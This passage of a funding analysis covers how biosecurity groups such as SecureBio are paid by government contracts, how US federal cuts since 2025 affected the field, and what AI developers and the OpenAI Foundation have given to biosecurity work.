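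The amount SecureBio will receive is not public. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million in six parts, while a copy of the notice in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists €9.33 million. Either figure gives an average of about €1.5 million per part. If the group's part was close to that average and its six organizations split the money equally, each would get roughly €85,000 a year. The actual split will differ, but the contract is unlikely to replace a major donor. It also took a long time to win, as bids closed in August 2025 and the winners announced the result in February.

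| Client and date | Recipient | Value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, January 2024 | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Not given |
| AISI, July 2024 | Deloitte | £400,000 | Not given |
| AISI, February 2025 | Deloitte | £950,000 | 12 months, with a possible 6 more |
| NIST, August 2025 | SecureBio, one of five suppliers | $331,800 committed, with a $3 million ceiling | One year, with options for four more |
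| European Commission, February 2026 | FAR.AI, SecureBio and partners | Not given | Three years |

### Awards for outbreak detection

SecureBio's military work began with a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US armed forces buy commercial technology. PHC Global (2025) announced in January that the unit had chosen it to develop an early-warning system using wastewater at military sites. The Defense Innovation Unit's *PHC Global — Wastewater ANTI-DOTE* describes software that looks for unusual biological signals before an outbreak affects troops. SecureBio does sequencing for PHC Global, so its income from the project depends on the company as well as the government. Neither PHC Global nor the government has published the value of SecureBio's share.

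Larger contracts have mostly gone to companies and established laboratories. Embleema (2025), a data company, announced a $5 million US defense contract for pathogen detection with two partners. In May 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) placed a two-year order with ARUP Laboratories for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for known pathogens. The order is worth up to $2,943,663 (HigherGov, 2026). Ginkgo Biosecurity won the contract for the UK Health Security Agency's *UK-Singapore Bilateral Aviation Wastewater Monitoring Pilot*.

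Working with an agency does not always bring enough money to expand. In a March 2026 update, SecureBio reported joint research with the CDC and Ginkgo on wastewater from airplanes. It also described a measles detection that reached local health officials seven days after sampling. The team thought it could cut the delay to five days and, with heavy investment, eventually to three, but it was still raising money for the work.

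### The case for government as the long-term payer

Security against pandemics is a public good. An early warning protects people who paid nothing for it, so private customers will pay for less detection than society needs. A government can tax everyone who benefits, and it has a reason to keep paying for work that a foundation might consider finished after ten years.

Public budgets are large enough too. According to a report summarized by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), federal funding for genomic surveillance, the tracking of pathogens through their genes, was about $360 million a year between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. The money supported about 1,500 sites covering some 45 percent of the US population. That annual funding was more than twice what Coefficient Giving's whole biosecurity fund had granted so far in 2026.

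A similar argument applies to testing. The AI Act gives the European Commission powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the Commission needs biological tests to use those powers well. A legal duty or power can outlast one official's interest in a subject, and it also gives the Commission a practical reason to buy new tests as models improve.

But a large public budget may include little money for this work. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* says that no US government program uses metagenomic sequencing at scale. It proposes that the CDC apply the method to 10 to 20 percent of the samples from its wastewater and traveler programs. SecureBio reports that a research network it belongs to produced most of the metagenomic wastewater data in a major public archive. Open Philanthropy's $3.43 million for SecureBio's detection work was about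 ten times what NIST had committed to SecureBio for AI testing. Philanthropy still appears to be paying to develop much of the technology that government might later buy.

### The case against relying on it

Secrecy can make it hard for a contractor to show other funders what it has done. In its July 2025 update, SecureBio's detection team described uploading wastewater data from Boston, Chicago and the area around Riverside, California, to a public archive. It reported no similar release of data from the military facilities and did not name them. The security reasons are obvious, but a donor deciding whether to support the team can learn more from its city work.

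Limits on publication affect tests as well as data. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping a test private is sensible because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions, but it may also prevent the nonprofit that built it from selling it to another government or using it in its own research.

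Government priorities can change before a project is finished. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (February 2026) reported that a new spending law had apparently averted a crisis at the CDC's wastewater program. Two months later, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the CDC would have no money to sustain the program after September 30. Both could be right, because the US fiscal year ends that day. The society had an interest in stressing the danger because it was asking Congress for more money. Still, a program that depends on yearly votes cannot promise its suppliers long-term work. Agencies can also end awards early, as happened to some biosecurity groups in 2025.

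Criticizing a client is difficult even when no contract forbids it. Open Philanthropy believed that federal work had made the Johns Hopkins center less candid by 2017. AI-testing groups could face the same pressure. A nonprofit that helps the AI Office evaluate models may hesitate to say publicly that the office is enforcing the law badly, especially when its contract is due for renewal.

Some groups have more than one government client. SaferAI, a partner in the AI Office contract, also won a £63,542.92 contract from DSIT in October 2025. A group that wants to criticize policy in public needs enough private money to keep working if it loses such contracts.

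## Cuts to US federal biosecurity funding since 2025

The US government suspended or ended thousands of awards after January 2025, so groups that had looked to it as an alternative to private donors lost money too. Global health security programs, which help other countries detect and stop outbreaks, lost the most. Domestic biodefense lost some large vaccine contracts, while the small federal budget for testing AI models on biology may have grown.

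A reported "cut" to federal funding can mean a change at any of three stages. The president requests a budget, Congress appropriates money by law, and agencies then obligate it, or commit it to particular awards. Congress can ignore the president's request, and a nonprofit receives no appropriated money until an agency obligates it and pays. Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026.

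### The foreign-aid freeze and the end of USAID

On January 20, 2025, President Trump paused foreign development aid for a 90-day review. Four days later the State Department ordered an immediate halt to new obligations, and agencies suspended thousands of awards, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025), a legal research service. Grantees had almost no notice. *Fighting for billions* (Miolene, 2026) reports that the AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition (AVAC), an HIV-prevention nonprofit, lost a third of its projected funds within about three weeks.

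AVAC and other groups had to sue to be paid even for work they had finished. A judge ordered the government to pay nearly $2 billion for work completed before February 13. SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* records that the Supreme Court let the order stand on March 5, with four justices dissenting. A nonprofit that bills after doing the work can therefore run out of cash even if it wins in court.

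Grantees did much worse when they sought money for future work. *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*, a series by the health policy research organization KFF, puts US spending on global health security in other countries at $1.25 billion in fiscal 2024. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran much of the wider global health program. Of the 770 global health awards KFF identified, the administration had listed 80 percent as terminated, with $12.7 billion still unobligated. Grantees might have received that money over several years, so the figure overstates what they lost in 2025 alone.

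On March 28, 2025, the administration told Congress that it would dissolve USAID and move its remaining health work to the State Department. KFF reported that many outbreak programs lost their government contacts and technical advisers as well as their funding. The Defense Department's programs also faced cuts that could eliminate up to 75 percent of their staff.

In August a federal appeals court ruled two to one against grantees who wanted the government to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The dissenting judge, Florence Pan, called the majority's view of the grantees' constitutional rights "as startling as it is erroneous" (OPB, *President Trump can continue to withhold billions in foreign aid, court rules*, 2025).

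*Trump administration withdraws request to the Supreme Court* (Howe, 2025) reports that about $15 billion was due to expire on September 30, and that Trump asked Congress in late August to cancel some foreign aid. The deadline helped the administration, and the Supreme Court let it withhold funds while the case went on. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in January 2026, and Democracy Docket, a site that tracks court cases, lists the litigation as continuing. A grantee could close years before winning such a case.

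The administration says it wants to end fraud and make other countries pay their fair share, and the White House repeated this argument in its 2027 budget. Those aims are legitimate, but they don't explain why it stopped payments before reviewing the programs. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the uncertainty forced grantees to furlough thousands of employees and close programs before they knew whether their funding would return.

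Some replacement money has come from the State Department. By June 2026 it had signed health agreements with 32 countries that include $12.8 billion from the United States and $7.5 billion from the partner countries, according to the Bush Institute's *Global Health Update* (2026). The Bush Institute reported in March that the department had also opened a grant program, worth up to $4.5 billion, for nonprofits, universities and companies. Awards start at $500,000, and projects have to support the agreements with governments. A group that lost a USAID grant for outbreak work in a country without an agreement would probably find little to apply for.

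The new money does not cover the whole loss. KFF expects combined support from the United States and the Global Fund, an international health financing body, to fall by 24 percent in 29 of these countries. The Bush Institute puts the totals at $17.9 billion for 2024–2026 and $13.6 billion for 2027–2029. Most of this money pays for general health programs, so the figures do not show how much outbreak work will continue.

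### A blocked cap on overhead

Early in 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, tried to cap overhead payments at 15 percent for every institution. Universities had long negotiated their own rates, so their biosecurity centers had more to lose than small nonprofits without negotiated rates, which were generally limited to 15 percent already.

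The cap never took effect. An appeals court upheld a permanent block on January 5, 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision* (2026). The judges found that the cap violated both the department's own grant rules and a restriction Congress had included in spending laws since 2018, as Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) explains. Universities also won court orders against similar caps at the National Science Foundation and the Defense and Energy departments, according to Raymond's *Trump administration cannot slash NIH research funding, court rules* (2026).

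These victories protect grantees from an unlawful general rule, but they are less useful to a grantee whose own grant has ended, because the appeals court ruled on a challenge to an agency-wide policy. Most small nonprofits also lack the lawyers and other income that the universities relied on during a year of litigation.

### The order on dangerous biological research

On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in ways that could seriously affect society. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), covers research that could have any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or evade detection. It also ended funding for such research in China and in other countries with weak oversight.

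The order was issued one day before an earlier policy on risky research was due to take effect. Institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18, NIH gave them twelve days to review all their projects and report any that met the new definition (Elliott 2025).

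The White House was much slower to write the permanent rules. Its deadline was early September 2025, but the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that month that no policy had appeared and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. Officials approved the policy on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal preparedness office. Until then, researchers had worked for more than a year under a broad order without knowing exactly what the policy would ban.

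The administration argues that such research can cause a pandemic through an accident and does little to prevent one. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the ban covers several broad categories and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society represents scientists who may lose grants, but its worry about scope is reasonable because the policy is no longer limited mainly to a list of named pathogens. The policy can still allow some borderline research after an independent review.

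Private funding does not necessarily exempt a project from these rules. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also monitor certain research that other donors fund, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions that violate the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility. A university might therefore stop a privately funded biosecurity experiment to protect its much larger federal income. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a federal working group will consider further rules for private research.

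### Vaccine contracts and new grant terms

The largest known awards that domestic biodefense lost were for vaccine development. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5 HHS began winding down the mRNA vaccine projects of BARDA, the agency that develops medical defenses against pandemics and attacks. These vaccines give the body instructions for making a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system.

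HHS said the August decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from three other contracts, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer. It let Arcturus and Amplitude finish their late-stage work. Because the 22 projects include proposals that had never been funded, existing contractors may have lost well under $500 million.

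Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other types of vaccine. Scientists quoted in CIDRAP's *HHS scraps further work on life-saving mRNA vaccine platform* said the decision would weaken pandemic preparedness. In an emergency, the critics have the better argument, because mRNA vaccines were quick to scale up during COVID-19. Even if Kennedy were right about how well they prevent infection, a new pandemic would leave little time to wait for a slower vaccine.

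In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025), vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned that the government might no longer reliably support biomedical innovation. Contractors that make other kinds of vaccines might share this worry, because HHS ended work on a whole technology at once.

Two days later Trump changed the terms of federal grants more generally. In his order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), he said that every tax dollar should improve American lives or advance American interests, and told agencies to add clauses letting them end discretionary grants that no longer fit their priorities. *Grant Slam* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that the order was effectively an admission that most existing grant agreements did not allow this.

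The order also told agencies to limit overhead and stop grantees from drawing money for projects without permission, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Executive Order Imposes Stricter Federal Control Over Grant Awards*. The overhead limit revives some of the pressure that courts had blocked at NIH, and the permission rule could leave a grantee waiting for money it has already been awarded. A board should therefore be cautious about including the later years of a federal grant when it estimates how long its funds will last.

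### What Congress appropriated and agencies spent

Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration proposed for domestic health agencies in fiscal 2026. Figures from ASPPH, an association of public health schools, show the gap between the request and the final law.

| Agency or center | Fiscal 2025 enacted | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $46.8 billion | $27.9 billion | $47.2 billion |
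| Fogarty International Center, part of NIH | $95.2 million | $0 | $95.2 million |
| CDC | $9.17 billion | $4.32 billion | $9.15 billion |

The State Department's main global health account received $9.4 billion, 6 percent less than the year before, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). The funding bill, which Trump signed on February 3, 2026, set minimum amounts for many programs, making it harder for the administration to withhold the money. Global health security received $615.6 million, including contributions to two international funds, according to Devex's *Congress steps in for global health*.

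Agencies did not reliably award the money Congress appropriated. Before fiscal 2025 ended, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that agencies had obligated around $7.5 billion from the main foreign-aid accounts, half of that year's budget. The following spring, the White House budget office said it would use older money, including about $2 billion for global health, to close down USAID contracts (Nagel 2026, *$2B in Global Health Funds Are Expiring*).

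In a letter published by Sen. Schatz's office (2026), senators objected that the withheld money included funds for global health security. Partners In Health, a medical nonprofit, accepted that closing USAID might have real costs but doubted that those costs could explain withholding more than a billion dollars. Another letter, sent in August from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), warned that agencies had yet to commit about $1.9 billion in global health funds to specific awards. Those funds would expire on September 30, 2026.

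The United States gave $100 million in fiscal 2024 to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, but the status of its US funding later became unclear. The administration listed CEPI's contract as terminated, although CEPI said it had never received a termination notice or any regular funding from the administration, according to KFF. Congress supported another contribution for fiscal 2026 but made the money available for one year instead of the usual two.

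NIH's international grants also fell while its total budget held steady. The agency made an average of 2,040 awards a year with foreign partners in fiscal 2022–2024 and 38 percent fewer a year over the next two years, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, which relied on internal NIH data. In May 2025 NIH barred universities from using their usual method of passing grant money to partners abroad. Some projects waited until the following spring for their next payment.

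Delays also affected domestic companies. NIH's small-business research grant program lapsed in October 2025, and Congress did not renew it until April 2026. Companies were unable to apply for about nine months, and some awards will not arrive until well into 2027, according to Duane Morris' *Inside NIH In 2026* (2026). A biosecurity startup that depended on such a grant could have lost more than a year to the delay alone.

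The fiscal 2027 request repeats many of the proposed cuts. It would reduce the State Department's global health account to $5.1 billion and close the Fogarty center, but leave funding for the CDC's Global Health Center unchanged, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. A House committee approved $8.88 billion for global health (Fleischer, 2026, *House protects global health and education funding in FY27 bill*). The committee's figure is a better guide to what Congress may accept than the president's, but recent experience suggests that agencies might not spend all the money Congress approves.

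### What private donors could replace

Private donors have rescued some programs, but they have far less money than the federal government. MacArthur's award to Sentinel, an outbreak-detection program that had lost federal grants, was unusually large.

| Funding | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Unobligated money in terminated global health awards | $12.7 billion | Several years |
| US appropriation for global health security | $615.6 million | Fiscal 2026 |
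| BARDA mRNA projects affected | Nearly $500 million | Several years |
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | More than $150 million | 2026 so far |
| MacArthur's award to Sentinel | $100 million | One award |

Coefficient Giving's entire biosecurity fund would cover only about a quarter of the yearly US appropriation for global health security. Its grants also pay for different work, such as DNA screening standards, which would do little for a health ministry that loses USAID's help with laboratories and disease reporting.

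Good Ventures could afford to do more, since it has access to far more money than the biosecurity fund spends. But donors are also putting large sums into global health, including an additional $3.5 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. That averages $1.75 billion a year, more than the yearly fall KFF expects in the 29 countries. If GiveWell directs most of it to proven treatments and prevention, as its record suggests it will, the money could save many lives without replacing much outbreak detection.

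### AI-biosecurity was less exposed

AI-biosecurity organizations mostly avoided the 2025 cuts because they had received little federal money. SecureBio, for example, reported no government grants in 2023 or 2024. Its agreement with NIST came nine days after HHS began winding down mRNA projects. NIST committed $331,800 in new money, less than a thousandth of what HHS said the mRNA projects were worth.

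The 2026 policy on dangerous research is also fairly lenient on AI work. Researchers may still use federal money to develop biological models and design new organisms on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign institution or person of concern. The ban can apply once they plan to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new group of agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

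Written tests of an AI model's knowledge should therefore be safe from the ban, but a laboratory study that used dangerous pathogens to check the model's answers might not be. The University of Virginia's study avoids most of this problem by using harmless organisms, and other evaluators could do the same.

The Genesis Mission, a federal program launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, includes biotechnology among its priorities, but it could fund new biological models without funding anyone to test whether they are dangerous. The May 2025 order called for updated DNA-screening rules within 90 days, but in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were still among those asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

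### Government as a fallback

A group that replaced its main donor with several federal awards could overestimate how secure its funding was, because federal agencies make separate decisions in normal years but all answer to the same president. Suppose the hypothetical organization with a 70 percent donor replaced that income with equal awards from USAID, NIH and the CDC. Its concentration index would fall from 0.54 to 0.21, the equivalent of going from about 1.9 equal donors to 4.7. But if one administration could end all three awards, its effective concentration would still be 0.54.

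Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2025, so public and private funding did not collapse together that year. In the spring of 2026, however, Coefficient Giving made sequencing a lower priority while the CDC's wastewater funding was in doubt. A group working on outbreak detection could have found it harder to get money from both funders at the same time, even though neither had left biosecurity altogether.

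Federal cuts can also weaken a group that never had a federal grant. Organizations that lose public awards will approach the foundations that fund it, and some of them are backed by famous universities or have programs that will close within weeks. A donor may reasonably help them first. If that donor then has $2 million less for AI-biosecurity, a small testing group could lose its grant.

Congress and the courts have preserved a good deal of federal funding, so biosecurity groups still have reason to apply for it. But these groups should not count on government money to replace a departing private donor's, at least until an agency has signed an award and started paying. The donor could help by keeping some money in reserve in case the public award ends early. Otherwise the grantee might have to look for another private funder when many larger organizations are doing the same.

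## Money from AI developers and the OpenAI Foundation

AI developers have become a large new source of money for biosecurity as US government funding has become less reliable. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, gave SecureBio $17.2 million to detect outbreaks faster. That is more than the $11.1 million SecureBio received from all its donors in 2023 and 2024. But SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for dangerous biological abilities, and it has to keep those tests credible while taking the foundation's money.

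### Four kinds of payment

Developers and the bodies linked to them pay for biosecurity in four ways:

- Evaluation fees: a developer pays an outside group to test one of its models and gets an assessment of what the model can do.
- Company and industry grants: a developer, or a fund that several developers pay into, supports a named project and gets research it may be able to use.
- Foundation grants: a charity that holds shares in a developer pays for charitable work and gets no product in return.
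- Investments: a developer buys shares in a biodefense company, hoping for better defenses and perhaps a profit.

Only the foundation grants have been large enough to replace a major donor. Fees can support part of a testing group, and company grants to nonprofits have mostly been small. Investments are useful only to companies, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Developers also offer free use of their models, but a nonprofit cannot use that to pay salaries.

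### Fees for testing a model

When SecureBio evaluates a company's model, the company typically pays. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for evaluating GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Such payments are common in AI testing, and there is a fair case for them. The company creates the risk, so it should pay to measure it, and only the company can give testers access to a model before release.

Fees are still a poor replacement for a grant. SecureBio earned about $326,000 from services in 2024, and the hypothetical organization would need almost thirteen times that to replace its largest donor. A fee that only covers the cost of a test also adds nothing to reserves, and the developer can hire someone else next time.

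Some useful work, such as an online dashboard that tracks how leading AI models perform on biology tests, has no obvious client. Open Philanthropy recommended $18,550 for one such dashboard in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard*. A developer has little reason to pay for a public comparison that might make its model look more dangerous than a rival's.

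### Company grants and the AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the AI developers that back the AI Safety Fund. Its latest awards averaged about $455,000. SecureBio received one to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Among the other grantees, Faculty AI is automating the search for ways to misuse models in biology, the California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect biological threats that imitate proteins, and FutureHouse is developing tests for AI systems that design experiments.

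A pooled fund makes a tester less dependent on any one developer, because rivals and outside donors share the cost. But the tester is still not independent of the industry, especially now that the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, runs the fund. The awards are also small. The hypothetical organization would need more than nine average awards every year to replace its largest donor's funding.

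OpenAI also makes grants itself. On August 17, it announced awards to 14 projects (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026), following a promise to help others test, challenge and build on policy ideas it had published in April. NTI was one of the recipients, chosen from more than 400 applicants, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

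NTI will study how model developers and biosecurity experts can share information about AI-related biological risks across borders and between laboratories. Laws differ between countries, so experts are often unsure what they may discuss, and NTI hopes to clarify the limits.

The 14 recipients share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000. NTI's share is not public, but an average share would cover less than six days of its biosecurity spending at the 2025 rate. Each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, so the credits could total up to 14 times the cash. NTI plans to use its credits to label and analyze more information than its staff could handle alone.

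### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and board

OpenAI renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation when it restructured in October 2025. The foundation's endowment is its stake in the for-profit company, so it can fund charitable work that the company would never pay for. But the two boards are almost identical, so most of the foundation's directors also oversee a company that its grantees may need to criticize.

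The foundation's wealth depends on the same company. A 2025 deal with Microsoft valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which would make the foundation's quarter of it worth $125 billion. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost the foundation $12.5 billion. Strict regulation of AI could cause such a fall, so the foundation's directors have a financial reason to avoid funding groups that campaign for regulation, even if they never act on it.

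In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. He may make the foundation more willing to support critics of OpenAI, but he is only one director.

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation, said that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. "AI resilience" is the foundation's term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor named biosecurity as an early focus. He also said that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would run AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, and that Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, would run life sciences.

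In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. He repeated the plan to spend more than $1 billion within a year, and put the total for resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead" at $25 billion. These figures should not be added together, because Taylor had said that the first $1 billion would include early spending from the $25 billion.

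The foundation has not said how much of the $130 million is for biosecurity. The money also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. If Zaremba divided it equally among the four areas, biosecurity would get about $33 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving has granted for biosecurity so far in 2026.

The $25 billion could matter much more, depending on how quickly it is spent. If half went to resilience and a quarter of that half went to biosecurity, biosecurity would receive about $310 million a year over ten years, or about $104 million a year over thirty. The ten-year figure is twice what Coefficient Giving has given so far in 2026. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted in December 2025 that the foundation had not said how fast it would give the money away, and Zaremba's essay set no schedule either.

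### The $17.2 million grant to SecureBio

The grant began with a conversation in May 2025 between Jeff Kaufman, who works on outbreak detection at SecureBio, and Yonadav Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit introduced Kaufman to Zaremba. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the foundation and continued the talks there. The announcement came about fifteen months after the first conversation, so an organization with only enough money for six months could not have waited for it.

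SecureBio's detection team, which now sequences nasal swabs as well as wastewater, takes about fourteen days to process a sample and report the results. The measles finding reached health officials in seven days, which was probably faster than usual.

Over the next year, SecureBio aims to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result to three days, raise its average weekly output to 80 billion read pairs, and extend its nasal swab program to three more cities. A read pair is the data a sequencing machine produces by reading a fragment of genetic material from both ends. More read pairs make it easier to find a rare virus in sewage.

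Saving eleven days could make a large difference if officials believed the warning and acted on it. If infections doubled every four days, an outbreak would be about seven times smaller on day three than on day fourteen.

Most of the savings in time depend more on better operations than on new science. The team plans to move samples faster, automate their preparation, process more of them in parallel and reorganize its software to use extra computing power in short bursts. That makes the three-day target fairly credible, and outsiders should be able to tell whether the team has met it.

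Reaching the output target depends mainly on money. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but handles far fewer because the supplies are expensive. At the team's earlier price of about $3 per billion base pairs, and assuming a common length of 300 base pairs per read pair, 80 billion read pairs a week would cost roughly $72,000, or $3.7 million a year. That is more than a fifth of the grant, before paying staff or collecting samples.

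SecureBio will also check whether its methods systematically miss any class of virus. Its staff and outside consultants will look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. This matters as much as speed, because a three-day system is useless if it can't detect the attacker's virus.

The new grant is about five times the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the same program in February 2025, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*. It came a few months after Coefficient Giving had placed sequencing outside its core priorities, and is the clearest case in AI-biosecurity of a new donor paying for work that the main funder was moving away from. But SecureBio could show the foundation a working system, built partly with Coefficient Giving's money. A new group would find it harder to attract a grant this large.

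The grant could also leave SecureBio with a funding gap. SecureBio says a system to protect a whole country would need significantly more money, and this year's results should help governments and philanthropists judge the cost. If none of them agrees to pay, the team will have higher running costs and a donor that has made no public promise to renew.

### Why the grant is restricted

SecureBio may spend the money only on detection. Its AI division, which tests models, has separate leaders, budgets and assignments, and its policy is to judge models solely on their merits. The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say. According to Kaufman, Shavit insisted that the foundation did not want to influence the AI division and asked to review SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies.

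Nonprofits usually prefer general support, and the foundation gives some. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, and the recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. With general support, SecureBio could have used money from the foundation, OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder, to help pay the people who test OpenAI's models. Restricting the grant makes the money less flexible but protects SecureBio's reputation.

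The separation is imperfect because money can move between the divisions indirectly. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years, which SecureBio could spend on either division. If the new grant pays for detection work that the general support would have covered, SecureBio can spend more of that support on testing AI. The foundation would then be helping the AI division without paying it. Outsiders could see whether this was happening if SecureBio published each division's budget and sources of income.

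### Grants announced since August

The OpenAI Foundation had not publicized another biosecurity grant by the end of September 2026. Its website still listed Zaremba's June essay as the resilience program's latest news, and its recent announcements concerned health data, forecasts for farmers and voice technology. Some of the $130 million may have gone to biosecurity groups that have not announced their grants, but nonprofits looking for money cannot plan around grants they don't know about.

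The foundation's nearest related award was for scientific data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for health datasets, including some on how diseases spread. One project will build open data for predicting how drug molecules move through the body. This could help scientists develop treatments in a pandemic, but it will not fund outbreak detection or DNA screening.

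### Investments in biodefense companies

OpenAI has also invested in biosecurity startups. In October 2025 it backed Valthos, a New York software company. A month later it led a $15 million early investment round in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI models and laboratory experiments to find new risks and develop defenses. Seetharaman's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* names three other investors but does not say how much OpenAI contributed.

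Red Queen Bio grew out of HelixNano, the vaccine company in which the FTX Future Fund had invested $10 million. HelixNano had also helped OpenAI develop tests of AI's biological risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, already owned shares in HelixNano and were due to receive shares in the new company. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500. OpenAI said that none of the three took part in approving the deal. It said its compliance chief and board members without a conflict reviewed it.

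Those precautions were reasonable, but the people reviewing the deal still worked with those who stood to gain from it. Similar conflicts are likely to recur because few people both invest in AI and know the small biodefense industry.

Investors, unlike donors, also expect a financial return. A company that sells vaccines or software to governments can offer one, but a group that writes free public standards for DNA screening cannot. A nonprofit could create a company to sell part of its work, as some universities do, but it would have to ensure that the company's need for customers did not determine which threats the nonprofit's researchers studied.

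### Free models instead of cash

Some of the largest commitments from developers include no announced cash for the recipient. On October 24, 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share consists of computing power, credits, model access and technical help. Earlier that month, Nvidia had pledged $250 million worth of computing power to UK research on AI safety.

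The lab will be an independent nonprofit. The government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says philanthropists should also help pay for it. Existing biosecurity groups may therefore compete with the lab for donations as well as work with it. The AI developer Google DeepMind will contribute scientists to joint projects and may provide access to its models.

DeepMind already had its own biosecurity program, which it started in July with its sister company Isomorphic Labs to prevent misuse of AI models and help others use AI against outbreaks. The two companies had formed more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

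OpenAI's support for the UK lab includes access through Rosalind Biodefense, a program it had started in May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the program gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. OpenAI covers the cost of access. Early users include the vaccine funder CEPI, and SecureDNA uses the model in DNA screening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Universities, nonprofits and small companies can apply.

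| Payer | Recipient | Cash | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio | $17.2 million | None announced |
| AI Safety Fund | 11 projects | More than $5 million | None announced |
| OpenAI | 14 policy projects, including NTI's | $1 million | Up to $14 million in credits |
| OpenAI and other investors | Red Queen Bio | $15 million, in return for shares | None announced |
| OpenAI | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | None announced | £100 million in computing and credits, plus model access |
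| Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | None announced | Up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support |

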